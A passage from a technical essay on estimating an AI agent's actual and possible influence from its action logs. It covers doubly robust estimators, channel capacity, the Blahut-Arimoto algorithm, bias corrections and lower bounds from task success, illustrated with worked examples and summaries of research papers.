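Since the formula doesn't divide by a propensity, rare actions don't cause large jumps in the direct estimate. The weakness of this estimate is bias. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, point out that the model is fitted without regard to the target policy, so it may be most accurate for actions that policy seldom takes. Nine-tenths of the workspace log is advice, and a model that doesn't distinguish well between advice and scripts might predict a rate of 0.30 for scripts,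 which would then be the direct estimate for "always run a script". Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, consider this bias especially troublesome because it is hard to measure from the data.

The doubly robust estimator starts with the prediction and uses the weighted log to correct it:

V_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | Sᵢ) m(Sᵢ, a) + wᵢ (Yᵢ − m(Sᵢ, Aᵢ)) ]

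The difference Yᵢ − m(Sᵢ, Aᵢ) is the model's error for the action the agent took. Suppose the propensity is correct and the model predicts 0.30 for scripts, or 30 external changes after the 100 scripts. There were 40, so the correction is 10 × (40 − 30) / 1,000 = 0.10, which raises the estimate to 0.40.

Now suppose the model correctly predicts 0.40, but the investigator believes that the agent ran scripts with a probability of 0.2. The weights are then 5 instead of 10, but the estimate stays at 0.40 because the errors they multiply add up to zero. With both mistakes, the estimate is 0.30 + 5 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.35.

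The general proof takes only a few lines. Consider a target policy that takes action a in situation s. Let μ be the true average outcome, m the predicted one, b the true propensity and b̂ the propensity that the investigator uses. The agent took the action with probability b, and when it did, the average correction was (μ − m) / b̂. The expected value of one term of the estimate is therefore

m + (b / b̂)(μ − m)

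Subtracting the true value μ leaves the bias:

(m − μ)(1 − b / b̂)

The product is zero if either the outcome model or the propensity is right, because the first makes the first factor zero and the second makes the second factor zero. For a target policy that chooses between actions at random, the bias is the average of this product over its choices. With both mistakes in the workspace example, the product is (−0.10) × 0.5 = −0.05, the gap between 0.35 and 0.40.

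| Predicted rate for scripts | Assumed propensity | Direct | Weighted | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (right) | 0.1 (right) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 (wrong) | 0.1 (right) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 (right) | 0.2 (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 (wrong) | 0.2 (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.30 (wrong) | 0.02 (wrong) | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.80 |

When both inputs are wrong, the doubly robust estimate can be worse than the plain prediction, as in the last row. Underestimating the propensity is more dangerous than overestimating it. If b̂ is too high, the factor 1 − b / b̂ stays between 0 and 1, but if b̂ is too low, the error can grow without limit. Weighting gives a rate of 2.00 here, which would mean that external changes follow 200% of decisions. *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning* (Kennedy, 2022) describes a variant called targeted maximum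 likelihood estimation, which adjusts the fitted models instead of adding a correction afterwards and can keep the estimate within its possible range.

A prediction is useful even when the propensities are exact. In the workspace example, the interval for "always run a script" narrows from 0.28–0.52 with weighting alone to 0.30–0.50 with the doubly robust estimator, and the right and wrong models give the same interval to two decimal places. A perfect model couldn't narrow it much further, because the log contains only 100 scripts and their effects vary. Jiang and Li make the general point that a good model removes the variation that comes from the agent's choice of action but not the variation from the environment.

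Dudík and colleagues tested the three estimators on nine public classification datasets. They turned each dataset into a decision problem by picking one label at random for every example and revealing only whether that label was correct. Over 500 repetitions, the weighted and doubly robust estimates were unbiased, and the doubly robust ones had smaller typical errors. The direct estimates were much more biased because a linear model fitted the data poorly. These conditions favoured weighting because every label had the same known probability of being picked, whereas the actions in an agent's log have very uneven probabilities.

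Weighting and doubly robust estimation are older than their use in machine learning. Dudík and colleagues credit weighting to Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 work on survey sampling. They credit doubly robust estimation to Cassel and colleagues in 1976 and to Robins and colleagues' work in biostatistics in the 1990s. They illustrate doubly robust estimation with a survey that many people don't answer. A pollster can give more weight to respondents from groups that seldom reply, predict the missing answers from facts such as age and income, or do both, as the doubly robust estimator does.

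### Several decisions in a row

An agent's influence often depends on a sequence of actions, such as requesting access and then using it. Jiang and Li extended the estimator to sequences by treating each step as a single decision whose outcome includes an estimate of everything that comes later:

D(t) = V̂(Sₜ) + wₜ [ Yₜ + γ D(t+1) − Q̂(Sₜ, Aₜ) ]

D(t) is the estimate from step t onwards, and it is zero after the last step. Q̂(s, a) is the model's prediction of the total outcome if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the target policy afterwards. V̂(s) is the average of Q̂ over the target policy's choices in s. The discount factor γ gives later outcomes less weight.

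The calculation starts at the last decision and works back to the first. Suppose the workspace agent makes two decisions per task, the outcome is the number of external changes, γ is 1, and the target policy always runs a script. An external change follows 40% of scripts at either step, but the model predicts 30%, so its predicted total is 0.30 changes from the second step onward and 0.60 from the first. In one logged task, the agent ran a script and a file changed, then the agent gave advice and nothing changed. Advice has a weight of 0, so the estimate for the second step is the model's prediction, 0.30. The script has a weight of 10, so the estimate for the whole task is 0.60 + 10 × (1 + 0.30 − 0.60) = 7.6. For a task that began with advice, the estimate is 0.60. A task with two decisions cannot have 7.6 changes, but the average estimate over many tasks is 0.80, which is correct.

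Jiang and Li prove that the estimator is unbiased when the propensities are known and the model comes from separate data. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an equivalent non-recursive formula for tasks with a known number of steps. Both formulas multiply the weights of successive steps, which can make the estimates useless in long tasks.

### Cross-fitting and confidence intervals

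An investigator usually has to fit the outcome model, and often the propensities too, from the same log. This can undermine the correction, because a sufficiently flexible model could memorise every recorded outcome. Its errors on the log would then all be zero, so the correction would be zero too, and the doubly robust estimate would be no better than the direct one.

Cross-fitting avoids this problem. The investigator divides the log at random into, say, five parts, fits the models on four of them and computes the doubly robust estimate on the fifth. The investigator repeats this until each part has been held out once, then averages the five results. This way, the investigator never evaluates a decision with models that it helped to fit. In an agent's log, all decisions from one task should stay in the same part because they are likely to be related. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for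 Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) presents a general method for combining machine learning with causal estimates. The method uses cross-fitting together with a type of formula that small errors in the fitted models barely affect, such as the doubly robust estimator. Kennedy notes that statisticians had been splitting samples in this way for nearly half a century.

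The usual 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the terms / n)

With correct models, this gives an interval from 0.25 to 0.45 for the difference of 0.35 between the two workspace policies. The interval relies on an approximation that improves with more data. Agarwal and Kakade also give a bound that needs no approximation, only a limit on the size of the weights. For "always run a script", with 1,000 decisions and weights of up to 10, the weighted estimate is within 0.43 of the truth with 95% probability. An estimate of 0.40 would then have an interval from 0 to 0.83. Jiang and Li remark that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic and that people use the approximation in practice.

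The approximate interval measures only sampling error, so it is trustworthy when the bias is much smaller than that error. The bias is a product of the two models' errors. *On Doubly Robust Inference for Double Machine Learning in Semiparametric Regression* (2021) states that, for a closely related estimator, the product of the two models' typical errors must shrink faster than 1/√n as the amount of data n grows. This condition is commonly met by having each error shrink faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 decisions, 1/√n is 0.01. Errors of 0.1 in each model have a product of 0.01, which is as large as the sampling error, while errors of 0.03 have a product of 0.0009.

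If the condition fails, collecting more data can make an interval more misleading. With the wrong prediction of 0.30 and the wrong propensity of 0.2, the interval from 1,000 decisions runs from about 0.30 to 0.40, and the true value is right at its edge. With 100,000 decisions and the same errors, the interval runs from 0.345 to 0.355 and clearly excludes the true value. If only one model is correct, the estimate still approaches the right value, but Kennedy explains that it may do so more slowly, and the usual interval may then be invalid.

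If the software around an agent records the probability of each action when the agent chooses, the propensities have no error. The product of the two errors is then also zero, however poor the outcome model is. Developers who hope to learn from their logs later therefore have a strong reason to store these probabilities.

Without recorded probabilities, an investigator depends on how well machine learning can model the agent's situations, which are recorded largely as text. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) reports that no known method reaches the n^(−1/4) benchmark for arbitrary functions of many variables, and that common methods with default settings may miss it even in easier cases. The paper also revisits a study of an online labour market that used the text of job postings to make jobs comparable. The estimates varied enough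 between reasonable choices of learning method to support different conclusions. An investigator with an agent's log should therefore try several models and report how much the results vary.

### Applications to language models

For a chatbot, the natural unit of action is a whole response. The response's propensity is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model generates one at a time. Because these probabilities are multiplied together, even slight differences between two models can make the weights extremely large or small.

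Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested how this affects the estimators. They tried to rank five versions of a language-model system using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and treated grades from OpenAI's GPT-5 as the truth. Weighted estimates put pairs of versions in the right order only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing, even after the researchers stabilised the weights. The doubly robust estimator was right 94.1% of the time, and the direct estimator 94.4%. Both of these estimators also used new responses from the versions under test, so their accuracy doesn't show that the log alone is enough. Adding the weighted log to those responses slightly lowered the accuracy.

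One of the five versions was a clone of the system that produced the log. All its weights should have been 1, but the recomputed probabilities were so unreliable that the log was only as informative as one 26% of its size. The versions that differed from the logging system had a further problem, because that system seldom gave the kinds of response they typically gave.

Landesberg and Narayan think that weighting may still work for short outputs, small changes in policy and choices between tools. Choices between tools are especially relevant to influence, since an agent's effect on its surroundings often depends more on which tool it calls than on how it words the call. The workspace example works because it treats "run a script" as a single action, but its estimate of 0.40 therefore applies only to the mixture of scripts that the agent ran. A new policy that ran more destructive scripts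 could have very different effects.

Often nobody can compute the propensities. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of models behind a commercial interface and models whose files have been deleted. One solution is to use a direct estimator, which relies on the outcome model alone. Liu and colleagues build an elaborate one by training a world model, a simulator that learns from logged runs how the environment responds, and letting a new agent act inside it.

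In six tests with four agent benchmarks, the method's rankings of policies had an average correlation of 0.82 with the true rankings. The doubly robust estimator averaged −0.15 and the best of the other methods averaged 0.48, although the researchers had given the weighted methods the logging model's probabilities. Five of the six tests compared only five policies, which were versions of the same agent with different amounts of random behaviour mixed in. The results also concern the accuracy of rankings, whereas an estimate of influence, such as 0.35, has to be close to the true value.

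Another solution is to compute the weights without probabilities. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) does this for a common situation in which people have graded some responses from an old model but none from its replacement. An automatic grader first scores the new responses. The method then corrects this score using the grader's weighted errors on the old responses, as the doubly robust estimator does. To find the weights, it converts all the responses into embeddings and weights the old ones so that together they resemble the new ones as closely as possible. It measures resemblance with optimal transport, which finds the least total effort needed to move one distribution onto another. An old response gets a high weight if it is close in meaning to responses the new model tends to give.

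Xiang and colleagues prove that OTROPE's estimate approaches the truth if the automatic grader's scores do. With an imperfect grader, the estimate still approaches the truth if the old responses cover the same region of the embedding space as the new ones and the grader makes similar errors on responses with similar embeddings. In one set of tests on Chatbot Arena data, the researchers estimated how often people would prefer a model's answers to its rivals'. OTROPE's average error was 0.049 for GPT-4 and 0.010 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with 0.088 and 0.065 for a doubly robust estimator whose weights came from a classifier. OTROPE's advantage was smaller with a simpler text representation based on word counts, and the doubly robust estimator matched it in one of those four comparisons and beat it in another.

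It is less clear that OTROPE would work for an agent's influence. People probably give similar ratings to answers with similar meanings, but two nearly identical commands can have very different effects, for instance if one deletes old backups and the other deletes current ones. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that the embeddings of two observations that differ only by a negation may be close together even though the observations lead to entirely different results. OTROPE also needs new responses from the target model. These are easy to get for a single decision, since one can ask a new agent what it would do in each logged situation without carrying out its answer. Over several steps, the new agent would reach situations that are not in the log, and Xiang and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

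These methods work when propensities are unknown, but not when they depend on something missing from the log. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study logs in which users choose the model themselves. A programmer's familiarity with a project, for example, may affect both which coding assistant they use and whether its code works. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a small randomised experiment, combined with replaying the models on stored inputs, is enough to determine how well each model would perform on single responses. The log of ordinary use is not needed, although it can make the estimates more precise. They compared six ways of using the log, and none was best in every setting.

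## Estimating possible influence from reweighted observations

Estimating capacity requires reweighting a log towards policies that nobody has specified in advance, rather than towards a single one such as "always run a script". Gao and colleagues, who used the imaginary city with few smokers to separate factual from potential influence, worked out how to do this with ordinary samples. They assume that there is no hidden common cause and that we know which variable is the cause. A log satisfies the second assumption because outcomes come after actions.

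### Equal probabilities or the best ones

Gao and colleagues consider two measures, capacity and uniform mutual information. The second gives every action the same probability, as Seitzer and colleagues did for their robot arm.

In the workspace log, external changes follow 5% of the decisions to give advice and 40% of the decisions to run a script. The agent gave advice in 90% of decisions, so its exercised influence is 0.065 bits. Its uniform mutual information is 0.141 bits. Its capacity is 0.142 bits, which it would reach by running scripts in 44% of decisions.

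The last two figures are close, but only the capacity stays the same when one action is given several names. If a developer registers the same script tool under nine names, equal probabilities mean nine scripts for every piece of advice. Uniform mutual information then falls to 0.044 bits, although the agent can do exactly what it could before. The capacity is still 0.142 bits, because the best policy divides the 44% it gave the script among the nine names. This matters for language-model agents because their actions are text. The same command can be written in many ways, so the number of distinct actions in the log depends on how the investigator groups them.

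Gao and colleagues argue for capacity from five axioms that a measure of potential influence should satisfy:

- It is zero only if the outcome's probabilities are the same whatever the action.
- If an action affects a second variable only through a first, its influence on the second can't exceed its influence on the first, or the first variable's influence on the second.
- The influences of two separate, parallel mechanisms add up.
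- It depends only on the range of outcome distributions that one can produce by mixing actions, and it never falls when that range widens.
- For a given set of outcomes, it is highest when some action brings about each outcome with certainty.

Capacity satisfies all the axioms. Uniform mutual information violates the requirement about the range of outcome distributions, because listing one tool under nine names can change the measure without changing that range. It can also violate the second half of the requirement about chains. Gao and colleagues show that a family of related quantities, the Rényi capacities, also satisfies the axioms, so the axioms don't single out capacity.

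### The nearest-neighbour estimator

If actions and outcomes both fall into a few categories, one can estimate the probability of each outcome under each action and calculate either measure from the resulting table. Gao and colleagues concentrate on continuous outcomes, such as the amount of a protein in a cell. For an agent, the outcome might be how much money was spent or how long a server was down.

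Mutual information is an average of log [p(y | a) / p(y)], the same kind of ratio as in effective empowerment. The estimator approximates the ratio by counting neighbouring outcomes. Suppose a log contains 1,000 decisions, 100 of them scripts. For each script, the investigator finds the distance to the fifth-closest outcome among the other scripts, so about 5% of script outcomes lie within that distance. If 2% of outcomes across all actions lie within the same distance, the ratio is 2.5, and that script contributes about 1.3 bits to the average, before a small correction for using only five neighbours.

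The estimator uses importance weights twice, to set how much each decision counts in the average and how much each neighbour counts in the overall total. The second use is needed because a policy that chose scripts more often would make script-like outcomes more common. For uniform mutual information, an action's weight is its equal share divided by its frequency in the log. For capacity, the investigator searches for the weights that maximise the estimate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this search could in principle stop at a local maximum, though they saw no sign of this in their simulations.

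They prove that both estimators are consistent, which means they approach the true value as the sample grows. The proof for capacity covers only a limited number of distinct actions and weights restricted to a grid of values. Both proofs also require a bound on the importance weight, which is the ratio between the action distribution that the calculation needs and the one that produced the data. This condition amounts to the stricter form of overlap that Ge and colleagues use, in which every action has a minimum probability. For capacity, the bound must hold for the actions that the best policy would use, and identifying those requires already knowing what the actions do.

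The theorems also give no convergence rate, so an investigator can't use them to determine how many decisions are enough. Gao and colleagues say that capacity is significantly harder to estimate when the cause has many dimensions, which suggests that it would also be hard to estimate for actions recorded as embeddings of long texts.

### A test on immune cells

The best test of the approach comes from biology. In *Conditional density-based analysis of T cell signaling in single-cell data*, Krishnaswamy, Spitzer and colleagues (2014) stimulated immune cells from mice and measured 11 signalling proteins at 13 times, from 30 seconds to 80 minutes after stimulation. They measured about 10,000 cells per sample and over two million in total. The proteins activate one another in a known order, so each link in the chain should be strongest at a different time. In the main chain, the links peaked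 at 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes.

Most cells had similar amounts of each protein, just as most of an agent's decisions may be routine. Krishnaswamy and colleagues therefore developed a measure called DREMI, which resamples the data evenly across the range of the first protein and is close to uniform mutual information. It found the right peak for all six links they tested. A standard estimator of ordinary mutual information got four wrong, and in two of those it put the peak before the cells had been stimulated. Sample size helped a great deal, because in a sample of 50,000 cells, a range containing only 1% of them still provides 500 examples.

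Gao and colleagues then tested how much data the measures need. They took 100 random subsamples of the data at each of several sizes and recorded how often each measure recovered the expected order of peaks. All three measures recovered it from the full data. With less data, capacity recovered it most often, followed by uniform mutual information and then DREMI. The result was the same for ordinary immune cells and for cells that had already been exposed to an antigen.

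This test checks when influence was greatest, not whether the number of bits was right. A separate experiment by Krishnaswamy and colleagues comes closer to checking the size of an effect. They used the natural variation between cells to predict that removing a protein called ERK2 would change the next protein in the chain 50–60% more in cells new to an antigen than in cells that had already encountered it. When they removed ERK2 in living mice, the difference was about 50%. This prediction from observation was correct, but it came from a fitted response curve, not from a number of bits.

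### A recipe for a small set of actions

An agent often has only a few tools, and an investigator can sort outcomes into a few kinds. The investigator can then estimate the effects with the doubly robust estimator and use a standard algorithm to search for the best policy.

The first step is to treat "always take action a" as the target policy and "outcome y occurs" as the result of interest. With m(y | s, a) as the outcome model's prediction, the estimate is

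p̂(y | a) = (1/n) Σᵢ { m(y | Sᵢ, a) + [1(Aᵢ = a) / b(a | Sᵢ)] × [1(Yᵢ = y) − m(y | Sᵢ, a)] }

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Repeating this for every action and outcome fills a table with one row per action. Each row adds up to 1 if the model's predictions do, but large weights can push single entries below 0 or above 1. The investigator must replace such a row with the nearest valid one before going on.

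The second step is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto devised independently in 1972. Chatzikokolakis, Chothia and Guha, in *Statistical Measurement of Information Leakage*, use it to measure how much a computer system reveals about secret inputs. The algorithm gives each action a score for how far its outcomes differ from the current mixture:

D(a) = Σ p(y | a) log₂ [ p(y | a) / p(y) ]

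where the sum runs over the outcomes. It then multiplies the probability of each action by 2 to the power of its score and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Actions with distinctive outcomes become more likely, which makes their outcomes less distinctive, and the process settles when every action still in use has the same score.

Suppose we start with the workspace agent's own habits, 90% advice and 10% scripts. External changes then follow 8.5% of decisions, and the score for scripts is

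0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.085) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.915) = 0.529

The score for advice is 0.013. Multiplying gives 0.1 × 2^0.529 = 0.144 for scripts and 0.9 × 2^0.013 = 0.908 for advice. These sum to 1.052, so the new probability of a script is 0.144 / 1.052, or 0.137.

| Round | Probability of a script | Score for advice | Score for scripts | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.013 | 0.529 | 0.065 |
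| 1 | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.459 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.034 | 0.396 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.047 | 0.342 | 0.111 |
| Limit | 0.443 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The calculation starts at the agent's exercised influence and rises to its possible influence. In every round, the capacity lies between the mutual information and the highest score, so one can stop once these bounds are close enough. The algorithm usually starts with equal probabilities, which here would give 0.141 bits immediately. An action that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, because the algorithm only updates probabilities by multiplying them. The office log has no data on deleting the backups, so the calculation would cover only the other three tools and return 1.58 bits instead of 2.

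The algorithm is fast for a short list of tools but much slower when each effect has to be simulated. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) judged it unsuitable for a robot that must compute its empowerment while it operates.

A single table for the whole log can hide influence. If an action makes an outcome more likely in half of the situations and less likely in the others, the two effects may cancel. It is better to make a separate table for each kind of situation, compute each table's capacity, and average the capacities, weighted by how often each situation occurred. This average is never lower than the capacity of the pooled table, but each separate table is based on fewer decisions.

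In *Potential Conditional Mutual Information*, Rahimzamani and Kannan (2017) extend the nearest-neighbour estimator to this case. The investigator chooses a joint distribution over actions and situations, and the estimator reweights the data to match it. They prove that the estimator is consistent under a similar condition, that the ratio between the chosen and observed distributions is bounded on both sides. In one simulation, they added up to 20,000 identical, uninformative records to 1,000 informative ones. Ordinary conditional mutual information fell to zero, while the reweighted measure hardly changed. An agent's log may also consist largely of repetitive records.

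They leave the maximised version to future work. Maximising over situations as well as actions would give the capacity in the single situation where the agent has most influence. That could be useful for a worst-case assessment, but it is a poor guide to the agent's influence on a typical day.

### Why estimated capacity tends to be too high

Chance differences in what follows each action look like influence. Suppose an agent has 20 tools, none of which affects whether a file changes. A file changes after half of all decisions, and the log records five uses of each tool. The true capacity is zero, but files in the log will almost certainly have changed more often after some tools than others.

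For K actions, J kinds of outcome and n decisions, mutual information calculated from observed frequencies is too high by approximately

(K − 1)(J − 1) / 2n

on average. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For the 20 useless tools, the formula gives 19/200, or 0.14 bits. It assumes that the log contains the actions in the same proportions as the calculation uses. Reweighting breaks this assumption, and the bias is larger when actions that receive a lot of weight are rare in the log.

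Maximising worsens the problem, because the algorithm gives more weight to the actions whose results look most unusual. In about 22% of such logs, files would change after all five uses of at least one tool and after none of the uses of another. The estimated capacity would then be 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome.

The upward bias in this example is general. For fixed action probabilities, mutual information is a convex function of the table of effects, so the information in an average of several tables is never more than the average of their information. Capacity is the maximum of this information over all action probabilities, so it is convex too. If the estimated table is correct on average, the estimated capacity is therefore, on average, at least as high as the true capacity. Doubly robust estimation can make the table correct on average, but it can't remove this bias.

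Chatzikokolakis and colleagues encountered the problem when they tested Mixminion, software that shuffles emails to hide who is writing to whom. They sent three messages through it in random orders 1,000 times and checked whether the order of arrival affected the order of departure. The estimated capacity was 0.023, but a system that leaked nothing could easily have produced a value as high as 0.0355. They recommend subtracting the approximate bias, reporting zero if the result is negative, and collecting many more samples than the number of actions multiplied by the number of outcomes. Listing one tool under nine names increases the number of samples needed without changing the tool's true capacity.

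*First-principles prediction of the information processing capacity of a simple genetic circuit* (2020) uses another correction. It computes the capacity for subsamples of different sizes N, plots the results against 1/N, and extends the line to 1/N = 0, which represents an infinite sample.

Sample splitting removes the part of the bias that comes from maximising. The investigator finds the best action probabilities in one part of the log, then uses them to estimate mutual information in another part. If one of the useless tools looked perfect in the first part and another looked hopeless, the algorithm would give each half of the weight. Five fresh uses of each tool would then yield an estimate of 0.09 bits on average instead of 1 bit. Subtracting the approximate correction removes most of the remaining bias, which comes from estimating frequencies. The probabilities chosen in the first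 part are probably not quite the best ones, so the method now estimates a value slightly below the true capacity. A low estimate is safer than a high one for someone who wants to claim that an agent has at least a certain amount of influence.

In the workspace log, which has only two actions and two outcomes, the bias is less than 0.002 bits. Sampling error matters far more. The doubly robust interval for scripts ran from 0.30 to 0.50, which corresponds to capacities from about 0.09 to 0.21 bits.

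### Influence over a chosen outcome

Capacity still treats all outcomes as equally important. *On Measuring Influence in Avoiding Undesired Future* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines influence power for cases where someone has named the desired outcome. For a single decision, influence power is the highest probability of success any available action can achieve, minus the probability of success if nobody intervenes. If success means an external change, the influence power in the workspace example is 0.40 − 0.085 = 0.315.

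With several decisions, the definition assumes that whoever acts will make the best use of every later opportunity and of anything learned along the way. An action can therefore have influence just by providing information. In one example, a doctor can test a patient's skin for an allergy before choosing whether to give a drug. The test itself has no effect on recovery, but its influence power is 0.162 because the result helps the doctor choose. Similarly, reading a configuration file changes nothing, but it may let an agent achieve much more with its next action.

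Tao and colleagues estimate influence power from observational data by fitting a model of each variable given the earlier ones and searching through simulated sequences of choices. They use a direct estimator, without a weighted correction, and assume overlap and no hidden common causes. In a simulated version of the doctor's problem, decisions based on their method succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 51% for the best alternative. With 100 or fewer samples, they succeeded only 43–46% of the time. In a case study using data from Bermuda, the method succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 73% for changing every available variable.

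Neither Tao and colleagues, Gao and colleagues nor Rahimzamani and Kannan tested their estimators on the log of a deployed AI agent.

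## The view that logs give bounds and not estimates

Reweighting changes how much each logged action counts, but it can't add an action that the agent never took. That is why the capacity calculation gives 1.58 bits for the office agent instead of the true 2. An investigator with only the log couldn't tell which figure was right, because the log would look the same if the fourth tool were just another way of renaming a file, and then the capacity would be 1.58 bits. The investigator could still be sure that the capacity was at least 1.58 bits and at most 2.

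Deriving such a range when the data are consistent with more than one value is called partial identification. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves that more data from the same policy can't resolve the ambiguity if the policy never takes an action in some situations. Two environments can then produce identical data and still differ in what the action does there. Telling them apart requires either an assumption linking the untried action to tried ones or an intervention that gives the untried action some chance of occurring.

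### What success proves about influence

An agent that reliably completes whichever of four tasks it receives must be able to bring about four different results, so it has at least 2 bits of possible influence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues develop this kind of reasoning into a chain of inequalities:

attainment floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ exercised directed information ≤ capacity

Their theorem concerns human users and the power that an AI assistant leaves them. A person has one of N goals, the assistant doesn't know which, and the assistant's behaviour is part of the person's environment. The proof doesn't depend on the person being human, so it also applies to an AI agent if we treat the tasks it receives as the goals and count users and other software as part of its environment. The result is less reassuring for an AI agent, though, because it guarantees only a minimum amount of influence.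 That is welcome for users, but people responsible for an agent usually want to know that its influence doesn't exceed a certain amount.

Capacity here covers a whole run of T steps. The maximum is over every way of acting, including ways that respond to what has happened so far. Because an agent reacts to its environment, the ordinary mutual information between all its actions and all the states can mislead. Suppose an agent does nothing but note, in a private file outside the recorded state, whether each incoming email is urgent. The notes match the emails, so the mutual information is high, although the agent has had no effect on any email. Directed information avoids this problem. At each step, it measures how much the actions so far help to predict the next state once the earlier states are known:

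I(A → ξ) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁)

The trajectory ξ is the sequence of states from S₀ to the end of the run. In the email example, every term is zero because the earlier emails already determine the notes. The exercised directed information is the value for the agent's actual behaviour over its mix of tasks. It measures exercised influence for whole sequences of actions, whereas EELMA handles one action at a time.

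Goal revelation is the mutual information between the task and the trajectory, I(G; ξ). It is the number of bits that an observer who sees only the states would learn about which task the agent was pursuing. The attainment floor comes from the agent's chances of completing each task. In the simplest version, e is one minus the average of those chances, and

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. If e is as high as the error rate of random guessing, or higher, the floor is zero.

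The exercised directed information can't exceed capacity, because capacity is a maximum over possible behaviours, including the agent's actual one. Goal revelation can't exceed the exercised directed information, because the task reaches the environment only through the agent's actions. Any gap between these two quantities is influence unrelated to the task, such as the effects of random choices. The lower bound comes from considering an observer who guesses the task by checking which one the trajectory completed. If the agent completes 90% of its tasks and no trajectory completes two, the guess is right at least 90% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits the observer's remaining uncertainty about the task.

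One of these steps is less reliable for an AI agent than for a person. A person's private goal usually affects the world only through their own actions, but an agent's task comes from somebody who may also act on it. A user who asks an agent to book a room might also book it themselves or ask a colleague to. The room would then be booked whatever the agent did, and an investigator would wrongly credit the agent. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also assume that everyone sees the complete state, which no office log records.

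An agent that deletes the backups at every decision exercises zero bits because its actions never vary. Directed information can also be zero when an agent's actions do vary. Suppose an agent's only task is to keep a server running. It checks the server every minute, restarts it after a crash and otherwise does nothing. Anyone who knows this rule and the states so far can work out each action in advance. Learning the actions therefore doesn't improve a prediction of the next state, and every term of the directed information is zero. This is true even if the agent has administrator rights over the whole network and a capacity of 20 bits. If the agent follows equally strict rules for N different tasks, its directed information equals its goal revelation, which is at most log₂ N. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider this the typical case, because an agent that pursues a goal competently acts with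 little randomness.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that high capacity can be useless for a person's goals by constructing environments like this one. A person has three steps to enter one of four rooms, each a possible goal. A board with seven switches is next to the doors, and the assistant decides whether the doors or the switches work. If the switches work, the person has eight choices at each step, flipping one of the seven or waiting, so there are 8³ = 512 distinguishable histories. The capacity is 9 bits, but the person can't attain any goal and the trajectory reveals nothing about which goal they have. If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps or stay outside, so there are only 13 histories. The capacity falls to 3.70 bits, but the person can attain every goal and the goal revelation is at its maximum of 2 bits.

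The quantities are closer together in the paper's random one-step environments, which had eight actions and five goals. Across 50,000 simulated states, capacity averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the attainment floor 0.274 bits. The floor was a little under half of the capacity, and these conditions favoured it because every outcome was a possible goal.

### The lower limit that a log can supply

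The attainment floor requires the chance that the agent would complete each task if it pursued that task, including tasks that nobody gave it. A log can't supply these chances, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend this floor for the design stage. For monitoring, they derive a satisfaction floor from two averages that a log can supply. P is the share of runs that satisfy the assigned task, and K is the average number of the N candidate tasks that a run satisfies, whether or not anyone intended it. A run would satisfy a task drawn at random with probability K/N. The goal revelation is then at least

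P log₂ [P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)]

The floor is zero if runs satisfy their assigned tasks exactly as often as they satisfy random tasks, and it rises as the difference between the two rates grows. The proof uses only whether each run satisfied the task, and relies on the fact that discarding detail can't create information. Unlike the attainment floor, this floor allows one run to satisfy several tasks.

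Suppose there are four possible tasks, every run satisfies exactly one of them, and in 90% of runs it is the assigned one. Chance would give 25%, so the floor is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.75) = 1.66 − 0.29 = 1.37 bits

out of a possible 2. With 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.88 to 0.92, which corresponds to a floor between 1.29 and 1.46 bits. Because goal revelation is never more than capacity, the agent's capacity over a run is at least this high too.

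An agent that never completed the assigned task but always completed one of the other three would have a lower bound of log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take this as a reason not to reward an assistant for goal revelation. But a positive bound is correct when measuring influence, because an agent that reliably does something other than its task still affects what happens.

The formula assumes that the candidate tasks are equally likely, but in a real log they seldom are. Suppose the office agent's three tools correspond to three kinds of task, and it always completes them. Treating the kinds as equally common then gives a lower limit of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. This limit is valid for capacity, which doesn't depend on how often each task comes up, but not for the influence the agent exercised, which was only 0.16 bits because nearly all its tasks were of one kind. Someone must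 also choose the tasks and label which ones each run satisfied, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that the estimate is only as good as these labels. They add that developers shouldn't train a system on the measurement, because rewarding the system for its own score would corrupt the score.

### What the untried actions could add

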